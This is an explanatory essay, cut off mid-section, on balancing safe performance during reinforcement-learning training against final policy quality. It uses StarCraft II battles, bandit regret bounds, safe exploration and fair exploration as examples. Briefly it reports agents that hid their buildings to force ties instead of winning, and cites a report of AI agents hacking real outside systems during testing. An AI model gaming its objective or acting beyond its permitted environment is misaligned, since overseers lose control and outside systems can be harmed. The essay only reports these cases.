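# Safe performance early in training versus the quality of the final policy in reinforcement learning, with StarCraft as the test case

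## The learner, its costs and the StarCraft setting

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make decisions by trial and error. The program acts, observes the result, receives a numerical score and adjusts its behaviour to raise later scores. The method suits problems where people know what they want but not how to get it. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, 2024) gives the example of chess, where the goal of taking the opponent's king is clear but the way to do it is not.

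A program that is still learning makes mistakes, and outside a simulator those mistakes can break a robot, lose money or injure someone. One program may quickly settle on safe but mediocre behaviour, while another behaves badly for much longer but ends up far stronger. Which is better depends on how much the mistakes matter and how long the finished program will be used. Researchers have studied this trade-off in theory, in simulated robots and in games, including StarCraft II, in which players gather resources, construct buildings and raise armies to destroy each other.

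### One battle, step by step

*The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019), usually shortened to SMAC, turned small StarCraft II battles into a standard test for learning programs. On the map 8m, eight Marines (basic infantry) fight eight enemy Marines that follow the game's built-in script.

Each allied Marine is an *agent*, the thing that learns and acts. The *state* is the whole situation at one moment, including the position and health of every unit on the map. Each Marine observes only a circle of radius nine around itself and can shoot only at enemies within six. An *action* is what a Marine does next: move in one of four directions, attack a particular enemy in range, or stop. After each step the team receives a *reward*, a number that by default depends on the damage it has dealt and the enemies it has killed, with a bonus for winning. An *episode*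 is one battle, which ends when one army is dead or time runs out. Running out of time counts as a defeat.

A *policy* is the rule by which an agent chooses its actions. Formally it is a function π(a|s), the probability of taking action a in state s. The *return* is the total reward an agent collects in one episode. Most algorithms give later rewards less weight, as in the definition that Li, Ji and colleagues (2025) use in *A Comprehensive Review of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Video Games*:

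R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Samvelyan and colleagues set it to 0.99, so a reward 100 steps away counts about 37% as much as an immediate one. The learner's goal is to find a policy with a high expected return.

The default SMAC reward reflects a Marine's death only indirectly, because a dead Marine deals no more damage. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (Shmueli and Shperberg, 2026) therefore adds a *cost*, which measures harm separately from reward. Each lost unit adds one to the cost. If enemies remain at the end, each surviving unit generally adds one too, so an army that hides until time runs out incurs the full cost of eight.

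The alternative is to subtract losses from the reward. *StarCraft II* (Vinyals, Ewalds and colleagues, 2017) does this in a practice game called DefeatRoaches, which gives 10 points for each enemy Roach killed and takes away 1 for each Marine lost. Losing nine Marines to kill one Roach therefore still raises the score by a point. A person reading the final score could not tell whether the learner won with few losses or made up for heavy losses with more kills.

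### Why early play is poor

An agent that starts without prior knowledge can learn what its actions lead to only by acting. Plaat (2020), in *Learning to Play*, compares this to moving to a new neighbourhood and finding a route to the supermarket. Following the same route every time is safe, but a shorter one may exist, and looking for it takes time and may not find one. Researchers call keeping to the known route exploitation and looking for a shorter one exploration.

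A common way to mix exploration and exploitation is to take the action that currently looks best most of the time and a random one otherwise. In their SMAC experiments, Samvelyan and colleagues started with every action random, lowered the random share steadily to 5% over the first 50,000 steps, and kept it there. Almost all actions in the earliest battles were therefore random.

Choosing actions at random works badly in combat. The basic skill in these battles is focus fire, in which several units attack one enemy until it dies and then move on to the next. A living Marine on 8m has at most thirteen choices (four moves, stop and eight targets). Even with every enemy in range of every Marine, eight Marines choosing at random would all pick the same target about once in 100 million steps. In DefeatRoaches, Vinyals and colleagues report that a policy choosing actions at random averaged 1 point,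 their best trained agents about 100, and a professional-level human player 215.

An agent that explores by choosing actions at random also does nothing to avoid danger. García and Fernández (2015) point out in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* that such an agent has to visit a bad state before it can learn that the state is bad. This can mean losing Marines in a simulated battle or crashing a real helicopter.

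### Two learning curves

A learning curve plots performance against experience. Two hypothetical learners each fight 5,000 battles on 8m. The *cautious learner* quickly reaches a safe but sub-optimal policy and stays near it. The *costly learner* does badly for longer but ends with a better policy.

| Battles | Cautious: wins | Cautious: Marines lost per battle | Costly: wins | Costly: Marines lost per battle |
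|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1,000 | 40% | 6 | 5% | 7.9 |
| 1,001 to 4,000 | 70% | 4 | 30% | 7 |
| 4,001 to 5,000 | 70% | 4 | 95% | 2 |

The costly learner's curve stays near the bottom until late in training, then rises above the cautious learner's, which climbed early and leveled off. Anyone who stopped the comparison at battle 4,000 would have rejected the costly learner.

Curves like these can show three separate things. The first is reward during learning, approximated here by wins. The cautious learner wins 3,200 battles and the costly learner 1,900. The second is cost during learning. Its total over all of training is the *training cost*, which is 22,000 Marines for the cautious learner and 30,900 for the costly one. The third is *final policy quality*, the expected return of the policy that remains when learning stops. The costly learner's final policy is better, winning 95% of battles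 compared with 70% for the cautious learner's. Whether those 25 percentage points are worth 1,300 fewer wins and 8,900 more dead Marines during training depends on how many battles the final policy will fight.

In this task, the better policy also loses fewer units, because winning a battle tends to keep Marines alive. In Shmueli and Shperberg's experiments with simulated robots, however, earning reward conflicts with avoiding cost, because the robots earn reward by moving but incur cost above a speed limit.

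Reward during training and final quality can differ even for one agent at one moment, because the agent is still exploring. Once each Marine's chance of taking a random action has fallen to 5%, at least one of eight living Marines, each drawing independently, still acts randomly in about a third of steps. Samvelyan and colleagues measure the policy without this exploration by pausing training every 10,000 steps and running 32 test battles with random actions switched off. Shmueli and Shperberg instead average over training battles shortly before a checkpoint, so their figures include any remaining exploration and should not be plotted on the same chart as Samvelyan and colleagues' win rates.

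The algorithm that performs better during learning may not learn the better final policy. In a textbook exercise, an agent crosses a grid beside a cliff, losing 1 point per step and 100 points for a fall, and takes a random step 10% of the time. The Q-learning algorithm finds the shortest path, which runs along the edge, so random steps repeatedly send the agent over. Another algorithm, Sarsa, takes the random steps into account and learns a longer path away from the edge. Sarsa collects more reward during learning, but Q-learning has the better policy once the random steps stop.

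### What "safe" can mean

Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez say the term "safe" is heavily overloaded in this field. Some authors mean that the agent's objective matches what people want, or that a human can step in and stop it. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) also includes resistance to adversarial attacks. These problems are separate from poor performance during training, where four narrower meanings of "safe" matter.

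The simplest meaning of "safe" is low cost, but we still have to specify whether that means the cost of the finished policy or of the whole of training. In the table above, the costly learner has the safer final policy, losing two Marines a battle, but its training is more destructive.

"Safe" can also mean keeping cost within a limit. The limit may apply to the expected cost of an episode, to the probability that the cost exceeds a threshold, or to the cost of each step. These limits provide very different guarantees. For example, a limit of four lost Marines per battle on average allows a battle in which all eight die, as long as few enough die in other battles.

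A stricter meaning of safety is never entering a *trap*, a state from which the agent can never get back to good performance. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (2012) defines safety by the ability to return. Many exploration methods assume that an agent can eventually reach any state from any other, but the paper argues that most physical systems would break before any reasonable exploration had taken place. Its algorithm guarantees that exploration is safe, though it may be suboptimal. SMAC has no traps in this sense, because a dead Marine stays dead only until the battle ends, and the next battle starts with all eight.

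Finally, many authors treat safety as low variance, meaning that results differ little from one episode to the next. This is appealing when a good average hides an occasional disaster, but low variance alone does not make a policy safe. A policy that loses all eight Marines in every battle has no variance in cost, yet it is much worse than one that loses either none or two. García and Fernández list three faults of variance as a measure of risk: it can understate rare and very severe events, it penalises unusually good results as much as bad ones, and people apply it to risks that it cannot describe.

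Geibel and Wysotzki (2005), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, illustrate this with a chemical plant that explodes if temperature or pressure goes too high. They define risk as the probability p that a policy leads to such an error state. If an episode counts as 1 when it ends in an error and 0 otherwise, the variance of that count is p(1 − p), so a policy that blows up the plant in 99% of episodes has the same variance as one that does so in 1%. In their grid-world tests, a policy that headed for the error states as fast as possible had no higher variance of return than one that headed for the goal.

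### The full game and the SMAC battles

StarCraft II is hard to learn because several of its features each make early play worse and late improvement slower. Vinyals and colleagues describe the main ones. Players typically see only the parts of the map where they have units and must send scouts to learn the rest. Games last from a few minutes to an hour, and an early decision about what to build may not matter until the armies meet. The interface offers roughly 10⁸ possible actions at any moment. *AlphaStar Unplugged* (2023) describes an action as a set of choices in which the agent picks a type of action, the units to carry it out, a target, and the time at which to look and act again.

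The main reward comes at the end of the game and is 1 for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss. At the pace Vinyals and colleagues used, about 180 actions a minute, the learner makes about 5,400 decisions in a thirty-minute game before it receives this reward. They also tried a running score that rises as a player mines resources and falls as units die. This score gives feedback much sooner but only partly tracks winning.

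Their first agents trained for 600 million steps against the easiest built-in opponent and never won a game. The most successful agent trained on wins and losses floated its buildings out of reach, which the rules allow, until the game ended in a tie at the thirty-minute limit. Most agents trained on the running score kept the initial mining going and built nothing. These policies were safe but mediocre, because each avoided something bad without leading towards a win. In 2019, AlphaStar reached grandmaster level in the full game after learning from human games and then from playing against versions of itself, as Li and colleagues recount.

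SMAC removes most of this. It has only combat, with no economy and nothing to build. In the full game a single controller usually commands everything, whereas in SMAC each unit uses its own limited view to choose among 7 to 70 actions, depending on the map. By default, rewards arrive throughout the battle, but there is also an option that gives only +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Some delay remains. On one of the original 14 maps, three ranged units have to retreat from five melee attackers while shooting at them for at least 100 steps before they benefit from the tactic.

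The small battles are useful for studying how much an agent loses while it learns, because losses are easy to count and researchers can repeat the same fight thousands of times. But units start each battle in the same positions, so a memorised sequence of moves can be enough to win. In *SMACv2*, Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022) observe that leading algorithms had come close to perfect scores on most maps. They tested how much an agent needs to see in order to win by training policies that received only the time step and the agent's identity number. On several maps these policies did as well as policies that could see the battle, and they failed to learn anything useful on only four.

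An agent that learns quickly on such a map may therefore have found little more than one good sequence of actions, so its speed is weak evidence about tasks in which every episode is different. Ellis and colleagues built a replacement, SMACv2, which draws new teams and starting positions for each battle. The blind policies no longer succeed there.

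## When quick, safe competence is worth more than a better policy later

In the 8m example, the learner with the better final policy finishes training 1,300 wins behind the cautious learner, having lost 8,900 more Marines. After training, it takes 5,200 battles to make up the wins and 4,450 to make up the Marines. If the final policy will fight only 3,000 battles, the cautious learner is the better choice on both counts.

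### The break-even point

The same calculation works for any two learners if we simplify each learning curve to a single jump. The cautious learner earns u_F per episode for n_F episodes and v_F per episode after that. The costly learner earns u_L for n_L episodes, a longer period, and then v_L, which is higher than v_F. Once both have finished learning, their total rewards over H episodes are:

- cautious: H × v_F − n_F(v_F − u_F)
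- costly: H × v_L − n_L(v_L − u_L)

The first part of each line is what the learner would have earned by using its final policy from the start. The second part is the reward it gave up while learning. The costly learner has the higher total when

H > [n_L(v_L − u_L) − n_F(v_F − u_F)] / (v_L − v_F)

This break-even point has to be at least n_L, because the costly learner's total is valid only once it has finished learning.

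Another pair of learners receives one point per win. The cautious learner wins 30% of its first 100 battles and 70% afterwards. The slow learner wins 10% of its first 2,000 battles and 95% afterwards. Compared with winning at its later rate from the start, the cautious learner loses out on 100 × 0.4 = 40 wins and the slow learner on 2,000 × 0.85 = 1,700 wins. Dividing the difference, 1,660 wins, by the slow learner's later advantage of 0.25 wins per battle shows that the two have equal total wins after 6,640 battles.

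The break-even point is much more sensitive to some of these numbers than to others. Doubling the cautious learner's learning period to 200 battles lowers it only to 6,480, but it rises to 13,600 if the other learner's final policy wins 80% of battles instead of 95%. Nobody knows the final win rate before the policy is trained.

Harm during learning raises the break-even point further. Suppose the learner with the better final policy also causes 300 more harms while it learns, such as damaged robots, and the operator would give up two wins to avoid each one. The learner then has 600 more wins to make up, which moves the break-even point to 9,040 battles. Each additional win the operator would give up to avoid a harm adds another 1,200 battles. The method assumes that later wins can make up for a harm, which is false if the harm permanently ends the task.

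An operator partway through training should ignore past losses when deciding whether to continue. After 1,000 battles, the learner needs another 1,000 at a 10% win rate. Switching to a ready-made policy that wins 70% would gain 600 wins over those battles, and the learner's final policy would need 2,400 battles to make up the difference. Finishing the training therefore yields more wins only if more than 3,400 battles remain. If the total is 5,000, training is worth finishing after the first 1,000 battles, even though it would not have been worth starting.

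### Impatience and tasks that may end

So far, a win in the ten-thousandth battle has counted as much as a win in the first. An operator who needs results soon would give later wins less weight. Let each episode count δ times as much as the one before, where δ is slightly below 1, and let the task have no fixed end. A learner that earns u for n episodes and v afterwards then has a discounted total of

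[u + δⁿ(v − u)] / (1 − δ)

For the same two learners, this gives:

| δ | Cautious: discounted wins | Costly: discounted wins |
|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 662 | 215 |
| 0.9999 | 6,960 | 7,959 |

The cautious learner is far ahead when δ is 0.999, and the costly learner is ahead when δ is 0.9999. The costly learner's first battle with its final policy counts 14% as much as the first battle of training at the lower value and 82% as much at the higher value. The two learners tie when δ is about 0.99982.

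The same formula applies to a patient operator whose task may end without warning. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (2019) interprets the discount factor as the probability that an episode continues for another step, and the same interpretation works for whole episodes. If the task continues after each episode with probability δ, it lasts 1/(1 − δ) episodes on average, or 1,000 at 0.999 and 10,000 at 0.9999. The learners tie at an average of about 5,550 episodes, compared with 6,640 when the length is fixed. The learner with the better final policy can fall at most 1,160 wins behind, which happens if the task ends just as it finishes learning, but its lead can grow without limit if the task continues.

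For the same reason, uncertainty about how soon the task will end can favour the costly learner. Suppose the operator thinks that δ is equally likely to be 0.999 or 0.9999. The costly learner is 447 wins behind in the first case and 999 ahead in the second, so on average it leads by 276. With a single known δ that gave the same average length of 5,500 episodes, the cautious learner would be slightly ahead. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) treats a smoother case, in which beliefs about the rate of ending follow a gamma distribution. The weight on later rewards then falls as a power of time instead of exponentially, so distant rewards count for more.

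The learner that performs worse early in training is at a greater disadvantage when the task keeps changing than when it might run unchanged for a long time. If a game update makes both policies useless every 5,000 battles, both learners have to start again, and the one with the worse early performance falls another 410 wins behind each time. It never catches up, however many battles it fights in total.

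### How good a policy to aim for

The break-even formula compares two given learners, but a designer can also choose when a learner should stop searching. *Satisficing in Time-Sensitive Bandit Learning* (Russo and Van Roy, 2018) studies this choice in a bandit problem, where the learner repeatedly picks an action and receives its reward, with no states to track. In the paper's simplest example, each of K actions has a fixed reward drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and trying an action once reveals its reward exactly.

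After t tries among K actions, any learner has at most a t/K chance of having found the best one. Finding an action within ε of the maximum takes about 1/ε tries, however many actions exist. Identifying the best of a million actions requires about 20 bits of information, while identifying the first one within 0.01 of the maximum requires about 8 bits, a number that stays the same as more actions are added.

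Thompson sampling, a popular algorithm, draws a guess about the rewards from its current beliefs and takes the action that would be best if the guess were true. With unlimited actions, some untried action always looks better, so the algorithm never repeats an action and keeps earning 0.5 on average. If each step counts α times as much as the one before, its expected loss compared with the best action is 1/(2(1 − α)). Russo and Van Roy show that a learner that settles for the first good enough action loses at most 1/√(1 − α).

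The bound is the sum of two losses. Finding an action worth at least 1 − ε takes about 1/ε tries, each losing about a half, so the search loses at most 1/(2ε). Repeating that action then loses ε/2 per step on average, or at most ε/(2(1 − α)) in total. A smaller ε makes the search longer but the final action better, and the sum is smallest at ε = √(1 − α). When α is 0.9999, the learner should accept the first action worth at least 0.99, and it loses at most 100, compared with 5,000 for Thompson sampling. When α is 0.99, it should accept the first action worth at least 0.9.

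The example is extreme because further search never leads to a final policy. In the StarCraft example, the less cautious learner does reach a better policy, and the cautious learner permanently averages 0.25 fewer wins per battle. That shortfall adds up to 250 discounted wins at a δ of 0.999 and 2,500 at 0.9999. The case for settling for a worse policy is therefore strongest when the best one can't be reached in the time available.

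Experiments with simulated robots also show that the preferred learner depends on the reward it has to reach. Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues (2026), in *SafeExplorer*, counted how often robots fell before reaching a required reward. They compared their method, which hands control to a separate recovery controller when the robot leaves a safe region, with PPO-Lagrangian, which adds a penalty for falls to a standard algorithm called PPO. On a robot called HalfCheetah, PPO-Lagrangian reached a reward of 2,400 in all ten training runs, typically after one fall. SafeExplorer reached it in nine runs, typically after eight falls, so an operator who needed only 2,400 would have had little reason to choose it. By the end of training, however, SafeExplorer averaged a reward of about 3,850 and PPO-Lagrangian about 2,750, although SafeExplorer's runs varied widely.

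### Failed training and copied policies

The less cautious learner may never reach its better policy. Suppose it reaches that policy with probability q and otherwise ends at the cautious learner's 70% win rate. Either way it is 1,160 wins behind after 2,000 battles, but its expected advantage afterwards falls from 0.25 wins per battle to 0.25q. On average, it then breaks even after 2,000 + 4,640/q battles, which is 11,280 when q is one half and 25,200 when q is one fifth.

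Daneshmand and colleagues counted a run on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, as successful if it reached a reward of 2,250. Their full method succeeded in all ten runs. A variant that treated the recovery controller's actions as the robot's own succeeded in two, and ordinary PPO succeeded in none.

It is also optimistic to assume that a failed learner ends at 70%, because it would need a cautious policy to fall back on. If it kept winning only 10% of its battles, the average final win rate at q = 1/2 would be 52.5%. That is below the cautious learner's 70%, so no number of battles would make up the difference.

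Copying the final policy has the opposite effect, because many users benefit from one period of learning. The learner that wins less during training finishes it 1,160 wins behind and needs 4,640 more battles to catch up. A single user would have to fight all of those battles, but a thousand users with a copy each would need to fight only about five apiece.

Even when a policy can be copied, users lose wins while they wait for it. Suppose they fight at the same pace as the learner and have no policy of their own. They could have had the cautious policy after 100 battles, so each of them loses 1,330 wins by waiting until battle 2,000 for the better one. Each would then need 5,320 battles with the better policy to make up the loss. Giving them the cautious policy in the meantime avoids this loss, and training it means giving up only 40 wins. An operator with many users may therefore want both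 learners.

### Who pays for early failure

The break-even formula adds up wins and harms without accounting for who receives them. In a contained simulator, early failures use computing time but injure nobody, so AlphaStar could lose any number of games against versions of itself without affecting a human player. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Gymnasium*, observe that researchers typically train agents mostly or entirely in simulation, where safety concerns are minimal. They expect more training to move into the real world because some things, such as people and machines sharing control, are hard to simulate. Simulated failures are harmless only if the test environment contains them, and Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) describes AI agents that acted on real outside systems during tests.

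Outside a simulator, the people put at risk by failures early in training are often not the ones who benefit from the final policy. A passenger in a car that is still learning to drive, for example, takes a risk that benefits later passengers. Using earlier data can prevent some of these failures, but people may already have been harmed when that data was collected. Similarly, SafeExplorer's low fall counts depend on a recovery controller that was trained before the counting began.

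In medical trials, the patients who receive a worse treatment are harmed so that doctors can learn. *Fair Exploration via Axiomatic Bargaining* (Baek, 2021) examines how this harm is divided among groups, using doses of the blood thinner warfarin as a case study. It measures the harm as regret, the reward lost compared with choosing the best option from the start. Baek finds that the policies with the lowest total regret divide it least fairly, because they make use of the most disadvantaged groups whenever they can.

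For example, suppose a new drug helps 40% of patients, but its testers do not know this yet. One group of patients can already take a drug that helps 80%. A second group is allergic to that drug and has to use one that helps 50%. Each test of the new drug means 0.4 fewer expected recoveries in the first group but only 0.1 fewer in the second. A learner that minimises the total loss will therefore tend to test the new drug on the second group, whose patients already had the worse treatment.

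Other people may learn from these tests while losing almost nothing themselves. *Quantifying the Burden of Exploration and the Unfairness of Free Riding* (2018) shows that someone who learns from others' exploration can keep their total regret below a fixed amount, however long they continue. The result holds under assumptions that standard learning algorithms satisfy. Users who receive a copied policy similarly benefit from exploration done by others.

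A long horizon does not solve this problem. Later successes may outweigh an early harm in the total, but the injured patient does not benefit from them. One response is to change what the learner minimises. Baek uses the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the groups' gains, and finds that the fairer policies add little to the total regret. *Collaborative Min-Max Regret in Grouped Multi-Armed Bandits* (2025) instead minimises the regret of whichever group loses most. Under either rule, an operator might reject a learner with high early losses even if it passes the break-even test, because the test counts only the total.

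### Whether weak agents do less harm

Early failure is easier to accept when an untrained agent can do little damage. *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2023), a survey of methods that enforce safety constraints at every step, describes tasks in which harm is unlikely early in training and becomes more likely as the agent gains skill. According to the survey, designers of such tasks often want a policy that is safe once learning has converged, even if it was unsafe during training. This weaker requirement lets the agent explore unsafe states, which can help it earn more reward. Safety from the first step usually requires designers to know much more about the task in advance.

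Speed limits for simulated robots, such as those in Ji and colleagues' tasks, fit this description. *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2025) gives the speed limit as half the top speed each robot reaches after ten million steps of PPO training. A robot that can barely walk is unlikely to exceed it, so most of the danger in these tasks comes with skill, and a long period of incompetence adds little harm. Ji and colleagues found that robots fully trained with PPO, which does not take cost into account, incurred 22 to 38 times the permitted cost on five of the six robot types and about seven times on the sixth, a swimmer. PPO-Lagrangian cut the cost by 98% but gave up 45% of the reward.

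Falling is different, because a robot can fall without having learned anything. In Daneshmand and colleagues' experiments, the simulated robot Ant fell about 37,600 times under PPO, or once every 213 steps, and finished with a reward of only 259. Go1, a four-legged robot, did worse under constrained policy optimization, an algorithm designed to respect a safety limit, than under PPO. It fell about 37,400 times rather than 17,500 and earned about a tenth of the reward. By the end, 96% of its episodes under constrained policy optimization finished with a fall, although the limit was 5%.

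These totals exaggerate the difference somewhat. A fall ends the episode, so a robot that falls quickly starts again sooner and has more chances to fall in the same number of steps. The totals also do not show when in training the falls happened. And a high reward does not always mean good balance. On HalfCheetah, PPO earned about as much reward as SafeExplorer but fell roughly 3,900 times, while SafeExplorer fell 15 times. The results on Ant and Go1 still show that an agent can be both weak and very destructive.

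The argument from weakness therefore holds only for harms that require ability. Losing Marines in SMAC requires none, since the enemy shoots at them whether or not they have learned to fight. Beginners lose the most Marines, so slower learning means more losses. Where harm does require ability, as with speeding, a slow start is less of a problem, but a quick learner needs more attention. A robot that can run fast after 100 episodes has 1,900 more episodes in which to break the speed limit than one that takes 2,000 to learn. Learning early is an advantage only if the robot also learns to obey the limit by the time it can run fast.

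## Why low losses during learning limit what is learned

The break-even calculations treated a learner's early losses and the quality of its final policy as independent, but the first affects the second. A learner can find out how good an option is only by trying it, and it loses reward when the option is bad. If it drops every option that looks bad after a few tries, it loses little but gathers little evidence about whether those options are bad. This connection is clearest in bandit problems, which have no states to complicate it.

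### Two kinds of regret

A multi-armed bandit problem has K options, and option i gives a random reward with an unknown average μ(i). In a Bernoulli bandit, each reward is either 1 or 0, so μ(i) is the option's probability of success. A single try reveals little about the average, so the learner has to try an option repeatedly to estimate it.

Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz (2011), in *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits*, separate the choice of what to try from the choice of what to keep. In each round t, the learner tries an option Iₜ. After n rounds it recommends an option Jₙ. With μ* as the highest average, they measure two kinds of loss:

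- cumulative regret: Rₙ = [μ* − μ(I₁)] + … + [μ* − μ(Iₙ)]
- simple regret: rₙ = μ* − μ(Jₙ)

Cumulative regret measures the reward lost during learning, while simple regret measures how far the final policy falls short of the best one. Suppose three StarCraft battle plans win 70%, 50% and 30% of battles. A learner that tries each plan 100 times has a cumulative regret of 100 × 0.2 + 100 × 0.4 = 60 wins. Its simple regret is zero if it then recommends the 70% plan, or 0.2 wins per battle if it recommends the 50% plan.

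Bubeck and colleagues use medical trials to show when each measure is appropriate. A trial for a severe disease is also the participants' treatment, so every wrong choice harms a patient and cumulative regret matters. A cosmetics company can test several formulas for a cream and then sell the one that moisturises skin best. Because the testing is separate from the sales, only the simple regret of the product it sells matters. The same goes for a Go program that simulates possible moves before playing one, because simulating a bad move takes as much computing time as a good one. A learner that fights only simulated StarCraft battles is in a similar position.

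### Why a learner cannot minimise both

Bubeck and colleagues prove that a strong guarantee on cumulative regret puts a floor under simple regret. Suppose that on every Bernoulli problem a learner's expected cumulative regret is at most C·ε(n), where ε(n) is a function of the number of rounds and the constant C may depend on the problem. Now take any three or more success probabilities, all different and none equal to 1. For some ordering of these options, there is a constant D such that

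E[rₙ] ≥ (Δ/2)·exp(−D·ε(n))

Here Δ is the gap between the best and second-best options. The floor is higher when ε(n) grows more slowly, and no rule for choosing the final recommendation can avoid it. The theorem refers to "some ordering" because a learner might favour the first option for no good reason and do well whenever that option happens to be the best, and rearranging the options removes this luck.

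The proof considers the case where the best and worst options both return nothing every time the learner tries them. The learner then has no evidence of which is better, so swapping them doesn't change its recommendation. In at least one of the two arrangements, it therefore has at most an even chance of recommending the best option. Any wrong recommendation is worse than the best option by at least Δ.

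If the learner tries the 70% plan and the 30% plan five times each, the probability that both lose every battle is (0.3 × 0.7)⁵, or about 1 in 2,400. With twenty tries each, it is about 1 in 36 trillion. More tries would make such bad luck very unlikely, but a learner with low cumulative regret can't keep trying a plan that has lost every battle. If the plan really were worthless, the learner would have to abandon it quickly to keep its regret low. The learner sees the same results when the best plan has merely been unlucky, so it abandons that plan too.

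On a fixed problem, the cumulative regret of a good general-purpose learner grows at least logarithmically. UCB (upper confidence bound) is a standard algorithm that achieves this rate. It scores each option by adding a bonus of √(w ln t / T) to the option's average reward so far, where T is the number of times it has tried the option and w is a setting above 1. It then tries the option with the highest score. Rarely tried options get a large bonus, so UCB keeps returning to them, but less and less often.

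With ε(n) = ln n, the floor becomes (Δ/2)·n^(−D), so simple regret can fall no faster than a power of n. Uniform sampling, which tries every option equally often and recommends the one with the highest average, does much better in the long run. Its simple regret satisfies

E[rₙ] ≤ sum over worse options of Δᵢ·exp(−Δᵢ²·⌊n/K⌋)

where Δᵢ is option i's gap from the best and ⌊n/K⌋ is the number of tries per option, rounded down. For the three battle plans, this bound is 0.0037 wins per battle after 300 battles and 0.00007 after 600. Each further 300 battles costs 60 wins and divides the bound by about 55. No learner can beat an exponential rate on every problem, because cumulative regret never exceeds n.

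Changing w in UCB produces the same trade-off. A larger w makes the algorithm try apparently worse options more often. Raising it from 2 to 3 increases the main term of the bound on cumulative regret by 50%. If the learner recommends the option it has tried most, doubling a large n divides the bound on simple regret by about 4 when w is 2 and by about 16 when w is 3.

### When low regret is still the better way to learn

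The theorem describes what happens as n becomes very large, and the constants can make the required n larger than in any real experiment. With three battle plans, if C is 4 in the problems used in the proof, the floor is about 0.1 × n^(−16.8). The bound for uniform sampling drops below this floor only after about 11,800 battles, when both are less than 10⁻⁶⁹ wins per battle, too small to matter. A particular low-regret learner may do much worse than its floor, so uniform sampling could overtake it sooner, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

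In Bubeck and colleagues' own simulations, which used 20 options and averaged 10,000 runs, UCB did better at moderate n. In one experiment, uniform sampling did well for roughly the first 80 rounds before UCB pulled ahead. The simulations never reached the point where uniform sampling overtakes UCB, and Bubeck and colleagues note that simple regret at large n is often too small for a computer to represent. With 20 options, uniform sampling uses 95% of its tries on options other than the best, while UCB soon concentrates on the few that might be the best.

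Uniform sampling also loses nearly all of its advantage if we fix n and consider the hardest problem of that length. No learner can guarantee an expected simple regret below (1/20)·√(K/n) on such a problem, and both methods come within a logarithmic factor of this rate. The exponential advantage appears only when the gaps between options stay fixed as n grows.

Keeping cumulative regret low prevents a learner from approaching the best policy as fast as possible, but it still guarantees a reasonably good final choice. If the learner recommends each option with a probability equal to its share of the tries, its expected simple regret is exactly E[Rₙ]/n. A learner that gave up 100 wins over 10,000 battles can therefore recommend a plan with an expected shortfall of 0.01 wins per battle.

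The cautious learner in the 8m example never improves on its 70% win rate, so its cumulative regret grows in proportion to n and it is not a low-regret learner in this sense. Its early losses are small only compared with the other learner's. The theorem compares learners that keep looking for the best option but differ in how often they try the others, so it does not justify settling early.

*Adaptive Combinatorial Experimental Design* (2026) describes a similar conflict between low regret and accurate inference about the options. According to the paper, Simchi-Levi and Wang proved in 2025 exactly when a learner cannot improve one without worsening the other.

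A learner's final choice depends on both the total and the timing of its losses. *SHPRR* (Nouli, Sentenac and Schiffer, 2026) studies a learner that must find the best option while keeping its total shortfall against a known baseline within a budget. A reward above the baseline's average refills the budget. The algorithm builds on sequential halving, which tries all remaining options equally often, discards the worse half and repeats. The learner loses more per try in early phases because the bad options are still included.

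Nouli and colleagues therefore allow more loss in the early phases. With eight options and a budget of 140, an equal split over three phases allows about 47 in each, while a split in proportion to the number of remaining options allows 80, 40 and 20. On one set of artificial problems, a near-proportional split found the best option in 93% of runs, compared with 53% for an equal split, but it had no such advantage when all the worse options were equally bad. In two of three contests based on votes for *New Yorker* cartoon captions, the near-proportional split did worse than a moderate one, because the later phases also need enough of the budget to separate the last few options. Still, these experiments support the high-loss learner's pattern in that, for the same permitted total loss, losing more at the start often led to a better final choice.

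### What changes in tasks with many states

In a bandit problem, the learner can try any option at any time, but in a task with many states, it may have to act badly to reach the situation it needs to learn about. *Beyond No Regret* (Wagenmaker, Simchowitz and Jamieson, 2021) gives an example with two actions in the first state. The better action usually leads to state A, but with a small probability p it leads to state B. The worse action always leads to B. The learner has to find the best action in both A and B.

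In StarCraft, A might be an ordinary battle and B a battle in which the enemy has surrounded the army. A good opening leads to B with a small probability p, while a reckless one always does. A low-regret learner mostly plays the good opening, so it gets little practice at escaping. If p is 1% and the learner needs 400 visits to B, it will take about 40,000 episodes. A learner that deliberately plays the reckless opening needs only 400 episodes for this part of the task. The ratio between these episode counts grows without limit as p approaches zero.

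This example may overstate the practical importance of the difference. If the final policy uses the good opening, it reaches B in only 1% of episodes, so a mistake there has little effect on average performance. The extra 39,600 episodes matter when the operator wants the exact best policy, or when later opponents will force the army into B more often. In Wagenmaker and colleagues' second example, which also concerns very precise learning, the number of episodes that a low-regret learner needs grows in proportion to 1/ε, where ε is the permitted shortfall of the final policy. Their algorithm, Moca, finds the best policy in a number of episodes that depends on the number of states but stops growing as ε shrinks.

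Low cumulative regret during learning also limits how far the final policy falls short of the optimal one. If an operator picks the final policy at random from those used during learning, its expected shortfall equals the average regret per episode. In the worst case over all tasks, this shortfall shrinks at the best possible rate.

Uniform sampling is harder to apply when there are multiple states, because choosing every action equally often in each state does not visit every state equally often. A long sequence of random actions may almost never reach the states that matter. In SMAC's random early battles, for example, eight Marines that choose targets at random almost never practise focus fire. Moca instead plans how to reach states where its estimates are uncertain, even when the reward along the way is low.

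### Staying close to a baseline

Cumulative regret compares a learner with the best option, which nobody knows in advance. An operator that already uses an acceptable policy may care more about not performing far below it. *Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a company that wants to try new website designs but cannot afford to fall more than 10% below its current revenue at any time.

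They call the current choice option 0 and require that, after every round t,

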